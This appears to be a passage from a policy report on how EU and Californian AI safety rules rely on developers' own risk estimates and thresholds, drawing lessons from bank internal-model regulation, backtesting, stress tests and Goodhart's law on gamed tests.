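| 2 times | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 5 times | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.04 |

The model crosses the limit of 0.05 extra successes a year at an uplift of 1.5. One team of experts might reasonably choose an uplift of 1.2 and another 2. Nobody could settle the disagreement by waiting, because an uplift of 1.2 means one extra success every 50 years and an uplift of 2 means one every 10 years. The number of attempts matters as much. With 4 attempts a year instead of 10, an uplift of 2 gives 0.04 extra successes a year, which is below the limit.

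If safeguards are strong enough, the disagreement may not affect the result. If they prevent 90 per cent of the extra successes, the model stays under the limit even at an uplift of 5. If they prevent only 80 per cent, the same uplift gives 0.08, which is over the limit. A developer that wants to release its model can therefore get a passing result by assuming a low uplift, few attempts or strong safeguards, and each assumption may look defensible on its own. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to explain these assumptions to the AI Office. California would let it publish a framework with no numerical limit.

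### How much the frameworks promise

Since these laws enforce what companies write, their effect depends largely on what the frameworks contain. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 54 per cent.

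The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20. In risk analysis, such a company would score only 39 per cent, so companies have less to learn from one another there. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The EU's Code describes both as part of one accepted way to comply, so the standard for signatories is higher than what most companies had promised on their own.

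These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Their benchmark also comes from an earlier proposal by one of their own group, and a different benchmark might have produced quite different percentages. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. For enforcement, though, the wording of the commitments matters more than the percentages. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final say. California would find it hard to fine a company for breaking a commitment worded that way. Most of these frameworks were written before SB 53 became law, so their vagueness can't be taken as an effect of the law,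 but the law gives companies little reason to be more precise.

### A proposal for common thresholds

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed that all companies share minimum thresholds, with each free to adopt stricter ones. They are mainly concerned that a company with weak or unverifiable thresholds pressures its competitors to match them.

The proposed cyber threshold would require extra safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a corporate network. Testers would set the number of attempts and a limit of 100 million tokens in advance, because models succeed more often when they can use more computation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview would both have crossed this threshold in April 2026, and their developers would have had to respond.

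The rule has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a single lucky run can't decide the result. But with the method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. Requiring a lower end above 5 per cent would work better, but GPT-5.5 would then no longer cross the line, because its two successes in ten give a lower end of about 2.5 per cent. Mythos Preview, with six successes in ten, would still cross it at about 26 per cent.

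They also estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm. This figure depends on inputs they chose to illustrate the method. About 73 per cent of it comes from phishing and other common attacks, which AI also helps defend against. The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the estimate. For biology, they propose no working threshold, because no available test is at once hard enough for current models, independently validated and relevant to the whole attack.

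For automated AI research, they propose a threshold of progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. Five times the trend for three months adds four extra months of progress each month, or 12 in total, the same gain as under Anthropic's wording, which doubles the rate for a year. On a composite index of test scores, Anthropic's models improved 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, well short of five.

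The figure of 2.7 is more than the doubling that Anthropic sets as its own threshold, but Mythos Preview did not necessarily cross that threshold, because the period was about four months and Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the increase. A company could therefore pass the common threshold comfortably while it remained unclear whether it had crossed the one in its own policy. A company could also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside audits may be needed to detect this.

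Nobody can enforce these minimums yet, and under SB 53 they would bind a developer only if it wrote them into its own framework. Anterola and colleagues think the EU's Code or a successor to SB 53 is the most likely way to make a minimum mandatory.

### When the developer changes the yardstick

Developers also change their tests and policies, sometimes just as a model approaches a limit. In November 2025, for example, Google reported in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* that the model had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in its existing set of cyber tests. Google had also written 13 harder challenges, and the model solved none of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had not reached its cyber threshold.

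There is a sound reason for such a change. When a model solves 11 of 12 challenges, the test can barely measure any further improvement. Anterola and colleagues reject one widely used cyber test for the same reason, because leading models score about 93 per cent on it. But a company can always write a harder test, and a model that fails it will look safe even if the old test was already hard enough to indicate danger. Google published both results, so readers can see the change. They could judge it better if the company had stated, before testing the model, what score on the original challenges would cross the threshold.

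Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. In the new policy, Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem" in which catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. On this view, a developer that pauses alone loses influence and customers to less careful rivals, and the world may be no safer.

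The argument is plausible, but the new policy weakens the pledge in a close race, when commercial pressure is strongest and the pledge would matter most. A company with a long lead can pause more easily. The policy also makes Anthropic's behaviour harder to predict, because an outsider would have to know how far ahead the company believes it is.

Anthropic can defend its decision to stop naming its biological evaluations in advance by pointing to a real problem with the old approach. In April 2026, it wrote of its lower biological threshold that it was "hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". Making a reasoned argument about each model may be more honest than precisely testing it against a badly worded threshold, but it also makes it easier for the company to choose criteria that the model meets.

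Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments in revisions without clearly explaining why. They argue that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting sensibly or backing away from its commitments. European and Californian law now require such records, but both allow a company to weaken its commitments if it can justify doing so. It is also unclear whether a regulator could ever have enforced Anthropic's pledge to pause, because Anthropic keeps a separate framework for legal compliance.

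### Comparisons with competitors

A marginal-risk clause lets a company consider its competitors' models when deciding how much risk to accept. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding another model prevents little harm and denies people its benefits.

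In the hypothetical calculation, suppose a rival's model already multiplies attackers' chance of success by 4.8. Compared with a world with the rival's model, a new model with an uplift of 5 adds 0.02 expected successes a year, which is below the limit of 0.05. Compared with a world with neither model, it adds 0.4. If the rival's model is certain to stay available, 0.02 better measures what the new release would change. But developers may take turns raising the uplift by small amounts. Ten releases that each raised it by 0.4 would take it from 1 to 5, and each would pass because it added only 0.04 expected successes a year. Together they would add 0.4, eight times the limit, although every company had kept to its framework. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively.

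The AI Office told the Code's signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 that companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, and with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the meeting as a chance to discuss how to implement the Code, so the Office's position is closer to guidance than to a ruling. Still, it puts the burden of proof on the company. A signatory that wanted to release the model with an uplift of 5 would presumably have to show that the rival's model provided an uplift of 4.8, which would be difficult without access to that model and its safeguards.

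The Code itself makes one such comparison, exempting signatories from the chapter's security requirements for any model less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption is easier to defend than a general marginal-risk clause, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a rival that sells access can still add safeguards or withdraw its product.

SB 53 itself sets part of the baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI model that chatbots run on. A developer can therefore leave instructions out of its assessment if a novice could find the same ones in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

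## How a mandatory measure changes a firm's own risk estimate

Under the EU's Code and SB 53, a developer's own estimate of risk can determine which safeguards it needs and, under the Code, whether it may release a model. High estimates are more burdensome than low ones, so the duty to estimate risk may change the estimate. A firm can report less risk than it believes there is. It can also copy the regulator's method and neglect its own, or move its effort from hazards that nobody measures to the one named in the law. But the duty can also improve a firm's knowledge by making it measure a hazard it had ignored.

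Banking offers the best evidence on these effects. Regulators have let large banks use their own risk models since the 1990s, and borrowers default often enough for researchers to check the models' estimates.

### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum amount. The first Basel accord, a 1988 agreement among bank supervisors, sorted assets into groups with risk weights from 0 to 100 per cent and required banks to have capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted total. An unsecured loan of €100 to a company had a weight of 100 per cent, so it required €8 of capital whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. Banks could therefore earn more by lending to riskier companies without needing more capital.

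Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default within the next year, and a formula in the rules converts the estimate into a capital requirement. At a probability of 0.38 per cent, a €100 loan requires about €5.19 of capital, and at 0.49 per cent it requires €5.85. The same increase in the estimate raises the requirement more for the safest borrowers than for risky ones. Under an advanced version, the bank also estimates other quantities, such as the share of the loan it would lose in a default.

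Supervisors must approve each model before a bank can use it to set capital. But the bank designs the model and supplies the inputs, some of which, such as the quality of a borrower's management, are matters of judgement.

### One borrower, two estimates

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how the German reform changed these estimates. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted internal models. Each of these banks switched its loans one portfolio at a time, usually over about five years, and had to wait for supervisors to approve the model for each portfolio. During the switch, the capital required for some of its loans depended on its own estimates, while other loans had fixed risk weights. The bank reported a probability of default for both.

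Suppose a manufacturer borrowed from two of these banks. One bank's loan was in a portfolio that had already switched, and the other's was in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks estimated the manufacturer's chance of default over the next year, but only the first could reduce its capital requirement by reporting a lower estimate. Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm in the same year and found that reported probabilities of default were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they affected capital requirements.

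The loans under internal models were no safer. Between 2008 and 2012, their yearly default rate ranged from 2.1 to 3.0 per cent, compared with 1.9 to 2.6 per cent for loans awaiting the switch. In an earlier draft, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) reported that the estimates used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. For loans awaiting the switch, the same banks' estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The financial crisis can't easily explain an error that lasted through the recovery and affected only the loans where a low estimate saved money.

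The banks' interest rates suggest that they knew the true risk. They charged an average of 8.8 per cent on loans under internal models and 7.9 per cent on the others, and the gap remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same firm in the same year. A bank that thought a borrower was safer would normally charge it less. This evidence is limited because banks did not report interest rates, so the researchers estimated them from repayments and company accounts, and only for a small part of the sample. A bank with little competition can also charge more for the same risk.

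The underestimates were proportionally largest for borrowers that the banks rated safest, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the estimate | The same, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
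| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirements on unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. Some of this gap is probably honest error. Any imperfect model will rate some risky firms as very safe, so firms with the lowest estimates will tend to default more often than predicted. Those firms account for €24.4 billion of the total. But honest errors should also produce overestimates for the firms rated riskiest, whereas defaults exceeded the estimates in all four groups of firms, including the riskiest.

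The problem was worse among new loans. By 2010, banks' estimates understated defaults by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. The banks therefore did not simply lower their figures for existing borrowers once a portfolio switched, which supervisors might have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left unfavourable soft information, such as doubts about a borrower's managers, out of the models.

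It is also possible that no bank deliberately understated risk. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model can offer the best terms and win the loan, so a bank tends to make the loans whose risk its model underestimates. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, although it doesn't explain why the banks charged higher interest. They compare the outcome to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are rewarded for meeting it.

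The best-capitalised banks in the German data did not show the same shortfall in their risk estimates. Global Credit Data's *PD Benchmarking Report 2019* (2019), which pools data from 26 large financial institutions, found that the default probabilities they used for regulation were typically higher than actual default rates. But the institutions supplied the data themselves, and a high average can hide low estimates at a few weak banks.

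### Banks with the most to gain

In the United States, Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loan. Large companies often borrow from a group of banks that share one loan, and since 2009 American regulators have collected risk estimates from the largest lenders in such groups. Their data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Plosser and Santos used the median estimate for each loan as a benchmark to see which banks reported less risk than the others.

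Banks with less capital estimated lower probabilities of default. The gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank was as large as 1 percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33 per cent. The pattern also held within individual banks as their capital changed, so a tendency for bolder banks to hold less capital can't fully explain it. It was strongest for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of banks with less capital were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that those estimates left out information the lenders had.

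This method doesn't require anyone to wait for a default. But if all the banks shade their estimates, the median is too low as well, so the comparison will tend to understate the problem.

The two studies differ on which borrowers' risk banks underestimate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest underestimates for the safest borrowers, because a small cut in estimated risk saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found more bias for riskier borrowers, because a bank needs a bigger cut there to save the same amount. Both explanations rely on the same curve in the Basel formula. Since that curve can explain either pattern, finding one of them is weak evidence that banks shade their estimates to save capital. The comparisons between weak and strong banks are better evidence of that motive.

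### Backtesting and its penalty

Regulators addressed shading early, in the trading rules they agreed in 1996. A bank estimates its daily value at risk at 99 per cent confidence, which is a loss it should exceed on one day in 100, or 2.5 days in a year of about 250 trading days. In backtesting, supervisors count the exceptions, the days when losses exceeded the estimate. The bank's capital requirement is its ten-day value at risk multiplied by 3 if there were four or fewer exceptions. The multiplier starts to rise at the fifth exception and reaches 4 at the tenth.

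If exceptions occur independently from day to day, an accurate model has an 11 per cent chance of producing five or more in a year, and the bank then faces a penalty for bad luck. If losses exceed a model's stated figure twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44 per cent chance of producing four or fewer exceptions.

The penalty can also be too small. A bank with a true ten-day value at risk of €100 million should hold €300 million. If it reports €70 million, it holds €210 million, and even at the maximum multiplier of four it would need only €280 million. A bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter therefore saves capital even after it is caught, unless supervisors also take another step, such as rejecting its model.

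*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations of exceptions at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 between 2002 and 2006 and 1.52 between 2007 and 2009, although their average for the whole period was 0.54.

When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase of about twice the average number. The link was stronger when the financial system was under stress, so the estimates were least reliable when regulators most needed them. Begley and colleagues also found that reported risk responded less to recent market volatility at weakly capitalised banks, which may be how those banks kept their figures low.

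To test whether the banks simply had bad models that failed in a crisis, Begley and colleagues compared banks just above and just below the fifth exception. A bank just below it has a strong reason to avoid another exception, which would bring closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier, while a bank that has already crossed has less to lose. Banks just above had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter. Some of that gap could still reflect worse models, but a model is unlikely to become so much worse between the fourth exception and the fifth.

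### Whether banks copied the Federal Reserve

American stress tests are the best place to look for copying. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 crisis, requires large banks to project how they would fare in a hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve ran its own models on the same scenario, and both sides published their results. A bank whose projection was much more optimistic than the Fed's could expect awkward questions, so it had a reason to build a model that matched the Fed's results.

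The evidence is mixed. Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015), from researchers at the New York Fed, compared the Fed's projections for 18 large banks with the banks' own from 2013 to 2015. In 2015 the Fed projected a combined loss of about $200 billion and the banks about $160 billion. This gap was smaller than in earlier years, mainly because the Fed had lowered its projection. But the gap in projected loan losses was about as large as in 2013. Since 2014 it had narrowed for most consumer loans and widened for lending to businesses. Data from 18 banks over three years can't settle whether either side was copying the other.

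The evidence that the tests made the banks' businesses more alike is stronger. In *United They Fall*, Gandhi and Purnanandam (2023) measured how closely bank share prices moved together after removing market-wide movements. The average correlation between pairs of banks was 0.10 to 0.15 from 2009 to 2013 and reached about 0.40 by the end of 2019. It rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more among tested banks than among untested ones, so other causes probably account for much of the increase. But banks that failed a test also became more like the others afterwards. When many banks hold similar assets, the same shock can make them all fail.

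Copying can also make a bank's own estimate worse. *Stress testing and the representative bank model* compared forecasts from a model of a typical bank with forecasts from models fitted to individual banks. The typical-bank forecasts differed dramatically from both the individual forecasts and actual outcomes. A bank that adopted such a benchmark would know less about its own loans, even though its regulator would recognise the number.

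Later reforms reduced the need for most banks to produce their own stress-test figures, according to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*. Til Schuermann, who helped design the US stress-testing regime, argues in *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models* that the regime depends too heavily on the Fed's models and should also use the banks' projections.

The Fed long kept the full details of its models secret. In 2017 it warned that firms could use the details to change their businesses, which might make their holdings more alike. But in October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and invite comment on them, on material changes to them and on each year's scenarios (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). American Banker reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, pointed to a growing threat of litigation, and that another governor, Stephen Miran, said disclosure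 would subject an obscure test to rigorous scrutiny.

In February 2026 the Fed had still not settled the disclosure rules. It decided to use mostly the 2025 models for that year's test while it reviewed comments (Federal Reserve, 2026), and Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported that the Fed would keep banks' existing stress capital requirements until 2027. So there are no results yet showing whether publication improves the models or makes copying worse.

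There is no simple answer in theory either. In a model by Zhao (2023), disclosing the regulator's models helps banks understand their own assets, but it also helps banks with socially undesirable assets manipulate their reports. Perhaps surprisingly, Zhao finds that the regulator should disclose its models when its assessment rule is more likely to induce manipulation, and keep them secret otherwise.

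### Effort that nobody measures

A firm can report honestly and still neglect whatever its regulator doesn't ask about. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In a simplified version with invented numbers, an AI developer divides its effort between a biology test that the law requires, m, and a search for unknown hazards, u. Its cost is:

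$$\frac{m^2}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2} + kmu$$

The value of k shows how far the two tasks compete. If the same few specialists do both, k is positive, because more work on one makes the other more costly. Suppose the developer gains 6 from each unit of effort on either task, perhaps because it wants to avoid accidents, and the law adds a reward r for each unit spent on the test. The developer does best by choosing:

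$$m = \frac{6 + r - 6k}{1 - k^2} \qquad u = \frac{6 - k(6 + r)}{1 - k^2}$$

If k is 0.5 and there is no reward, the developer puts 4 units of effort into testing and 4 into the search. A reward of 3 raises testing to 8 units and cuts the search to 2. A reward of 6 raises testing to 12 and ends the search. The developer works harder overall, but the public is worse off if a unit of searching prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit of testing.

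The result reverses if the tasks help each other. With k at -0.5, a reward of 3 raises the search from 12 units to 14. This might happen if a laboratory built for the required test also helped the firm find unexpected hazards. Holmström and Milgrom's model implies that when tasks compete and an important one can't be measured, it may be better to reward the measurable one weakly or not at all.

Banks seem to have moved risk in this way. Gandhi and Purnanandam examined factors from the Fed's scenarios and found that stress-tested banks increased their exposure to a source of risk unrelated to those factors more than untested banks did. In Germany, banks using the advanced approach estimated more quantities themselves, and their loans tended to have lower risk weights but higher losses than loans under the simpler approach. Their estimates of the probability of default, however, were less biased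 in later years. Behn and colleagues suggest that these banks may have skewed the figures that supervisors found harder to check, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The EU's Code partly addresses this problem by requiring open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The AI Office can check whether a developer ran such tests, but will find it much harder to judge how thorough they were.

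### When a duty produces new knowledge

Banks probably also learned something about measuring risk from the German reform. To win approval, a bank had to build an extensive risk management system and show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. Behn and colleagues found that the approved models were slightly better than those awaiting approval at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, even though the default probabilities they estimated were too low. Banks began with the portfolios where they had the best models and the most data, so the reform doesn't account for all of the difference.

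A bank can therefore become better at ranking its borrowers while reporting too little risk for nearly all of them. Similarly, an AI developer that has to assess every model may learn which is the most dangerous and still place all of them below its threshold. A regulator could then learn more by comparing the results of two models that the developer tested in the same way than from the developer's verdict on either one.

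### Limiting what a low estimate can save

Basel III, the current set of standards, keeps internal models but adds an output floor. Under the final version, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standardised approach. If the standardised figure is €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion, and shading its estimates down further wouldn't reduce that amount.

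The floor would have made a large difference to the German loans that looked safest. Under the old fixed weight, €100 of this lending required €8 of capital, so a floor on these loans alone would have been €5.80. The banks' estimates implied a requirement of €1.90, and actual defaults implied €6.10. In practice the floor applies to a bank's total, so a bank with high requirements on other assets could have continued some of the shading.

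A floor doesn't make banks estimate their risk more honestly. A bank above the floor can still gain by understating its risk, and a bank whose loans are very safe has to hold the same capital as one that only claims they are. *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013) presents a theoretical model in which tightening capital requirements to compensate for unreliable models reduces lending, which encourages more banks to adopt optimistic models and can increase risk.

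An AI law could set a similar floor by requiring minimum safeguards for certain models, whatever risk their developers report. This has a large advantage for rare disasters, because it doesn't depend on finding out later whether an estimate was right. But a bank's floor relies on a standard measure that the bank doesn't control. Biological hazards have no agreed test that could serve as such a measure, and training compute is a poor substitute.

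### Why backtesting fails for catastrophes

Trading provides about 250 observations a year, and a bad estimate can show up within months. A catastrophe from an AI model may never happen, even if the developer has badly underestimated its risk. If the true risk is 1 per cent a year and the years are independent, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is:

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.95$$

If the risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of five years without one is about 0.951. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 0.995. Suppose a regulator begins by thinking these two levels of risk equally likely. After five years without a catastrophe, it should still give the higher one a probability of about 49 per cent. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk was below 1 per cent, and no model will stay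 in use for that long.

Combining developers' records helps a little. If 20 companies each had a model with an independent 1 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe in five years would be about 37 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if each risk was 0.1 per cent. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence that the average risk was low, but it would not show which companies had skewed their estimates. The risks are also unlikely to be independent if developers use similar methods.

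Regulators can backtest predictions about minor events, such as how often users will get around a safeguard, because these events are common enough to count. A developer that predicted them well would deserve more trust. But its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe also depends on how many people will attempt an attack and how society will respond, and success at predicting jailbreaks is weak evidence that it can predict either. Plosser and Santos's approach may transfer better to AI. If several assessors rated the risk of each model, a regulator could see whether the developer's rating was consistently the lowest, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

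### What is known about AI developers

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. No published study appears to have measured how either law changed developers' risk estimates. The evidence consists of a few companies' policies and reports from a period when models, tests and competition were also changing quickly.

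Legal duties seem to have kept persuasion on OpenAI's list of hazards and cyberattacks on Anthropic's, although each company dropped the hazard from its main policy. This is the clearest sign of an effect. It is harder to tell whether the companies learned anything new by assessing these hazards or did only enough to satisfy the requirement.

There is no good evidence that developers shade their risk estimates. Doubtful judgements about thresholds are not enough to show it, because nobody has an equivalent of banks' loan default rates to compare them with. A bank can hold less capital with every small reduction in its risk estimate, while a developer gains mostly by staying below a threshold, so shading would be most likely when a model is close to one. Developers also want customers and investors to believe that their models are very capable, which may discourage them from hiding an ability.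 However, they can still advertise the ability and report a low risk by citing their safeguards.

It is also unclear whether legal exposure makes developers' statements vaguer or more careful. SB 53 gives developers a reason to be vague, since the state would find it hard to fine a company for breaking a loosely worded promise. But many frameworks were vague before the law, and Anthropic gave a scientific reason for no longer naming its biological tests in advance.

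SB 53 also gives developers some reason to take care, because it protects statements about risk that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that records its evidence and explains its uncertainty has a better defence than one that guesses. OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber might reflect such care. However, Anthropic had already taken a similar precaution over biology in May 2025, before either law's duties began. A statement that a company can't rule something out is also very hard to prove false, so it can be legally convenient as well as careful.

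Companies may also be more precise with regulators than they are publicly. Signatories give the AI Office much more detail than they have to publish, so someone who reads only the public summaries could mistake confidentiality for a lack of careful work.

Researchers could test some of these explanations by counting the commitments in each framework that an outsider could check, such as numbers, dates and named tests, before and after a law applied to the company. SB 53's framework duty covers only large developers, so smaller companies with similar models would offer a comparison, much as the loans awaiting approval did in Germany. Researchers would also need something like the interest rates to show what a company believes when it isn't reporting to a regulator. The limits a developer puts on its employees' use of a model might work, since a company that calls a model low-risk but lets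 few of its staff use it may be more worried than it reports.

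## How fixed tests are gamed

A developer can report a test result truthfully and still mislead a regulator if it has found a way to score well without making its model safer. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now apply this principle, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that someone gains from meeting.

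### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Variant | How the measure fails | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors | The model with the best score on a safety test is usually less safe than its score suggests |
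| Extremal | The score tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes | Written biology scores track practical help among weak models, but not among models that have all mastered the textbooks |
| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that doesn't affect the goal | A developer trains a model to write longer answers because good answers tend to be long, and the answers get longer but no better |
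| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A developer trains its model on the regulator's test questions |

The example of longer answers comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied what happens when developers train a model against an imperfect stand-in for human judgement.

The regressional variant needs no bad faith at all. Suppose a score M is the sum of a model's true safety G and a random error, and that both follow a bell curve. The expected true safety of a model with a given score is:

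$$E[G \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_e^2}(M - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average score, and the two variances measure how much true safety and the test's errors vary between models. If the variances are equal and the average is 60, a model that scores 90 has an expected true safety of 75. A regulator that knows how noisy the test is can discount high scores this way, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant the easiest to beat.

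The correction fails if very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are more common than equally extreme differences in the thing measured, the highest scorers can have worse true values than those ranked below them. A scoring bug that occasionally gives full marks could have this effect on a safety test, because the models that triggered the bug would fill the top places.

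### A cut-off that firms can game

A small model shows what a regulator can do about deliberate gaming. Suppose a law sets a cut-off T on a 100-point safety test. Passing is worth V to a firm, and each point it gains without becoming safer costs c. A firm with an honest score of s has to add T − s points, so gaming pays when:

$$c(T - s) < V \quad \text{or} \quad s > T - \frac{V}{c}$$

Suppose a firm gains V from passing a test with threshold T, and each point it adds to its score by gaming costs c. A firm that scores below T will game the test if its score is above T − V/c. With T = 80, V = 10 and c = 1, every firm above 70 passes. A firm at 75, for example, spends 5 on gaming and gains 10 from passing.

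A regulator that knows these figures can raise the cut-off to 90. A firm at 79 would then need 11 more points, which costs more than the 10 that passing is worth, so it doesn't try, and the effective cut-off returns to 80. But firms between 80 and 90 now have to game the test too, even though the regulator considers them safe enough. A firm at 88 that refuses to game on principle fails, while a firm at 81 that games the test passes. The value of passing, V, can also change without warning. If a rival's new release raises V to 15, every firm above 75 can game its way past a cut-off of 90.

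In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) analyse a more general version of this problem, with emissions tests as one example. They find that the regulator's best test sets a stricter standard than the one the regulator cares about, and relies on acceptable firms falsifying their results to meet it. If falsification is expensive enough, every acceptable firm passes and every unacceptable one fails, as in the example with a cut-off of 90.

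Gaming is harder to deal with when it is cheap. If c falls to 0.4, a firm will inflate its score by up to 25 points, so the regulator would need a cut-off of 105, which is impossible on a 100-point test. Perez-Richet and Skreta's solution is to set the standard as high as possible and approve some weaker firms at random, just often enough that they gain nothing by cheating. A firm at 79 would pay 8.4 to reach a cut-off of 100 and gain 1.6 overall, so the regulator would have to approve it 16 per cent of the time without any gaming. A legislature seems unlikely to enact a rule that approves unsafe AI models at random.

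Being able to detect falsification helps most when gaming a test takes few resources. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that if gaming takes no resources, a test provides useful information only if the tester can detect falsification.

The regulator could also require several tests. A firm with an honest score of 76 on each of three tests would have to spend 12 to reach 80 on all of them, which is more than passing is worth. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco recommend several measures that constrain one another, and warn against merging them into a single score that hides the trade-offs. Using several tests doesn't give this protection if one trick raises all the scores together. It also fails more safe models by accident. If each test wrongly fails 5 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, about 14 per cent will fail at least one of three.

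### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

The EU adopted limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars in 2009, and it uses a laboratory test to determine whether manufacturers meet them. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. The test procedure stayed much the same over that period, so much of the increase probably came from manufacturers learning to do well on the test.

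A more realistic test began to replace the old one in 2017. It clearly narrowed the gap, but the gap has started to grow again. Data from fuel meters inside the cars show a gap of 18 per cent for 2021 and 19 per cent for 2023. Drivers' own reports, which are more comparable with the older figures, show a gap of 11 to 12 per cent.

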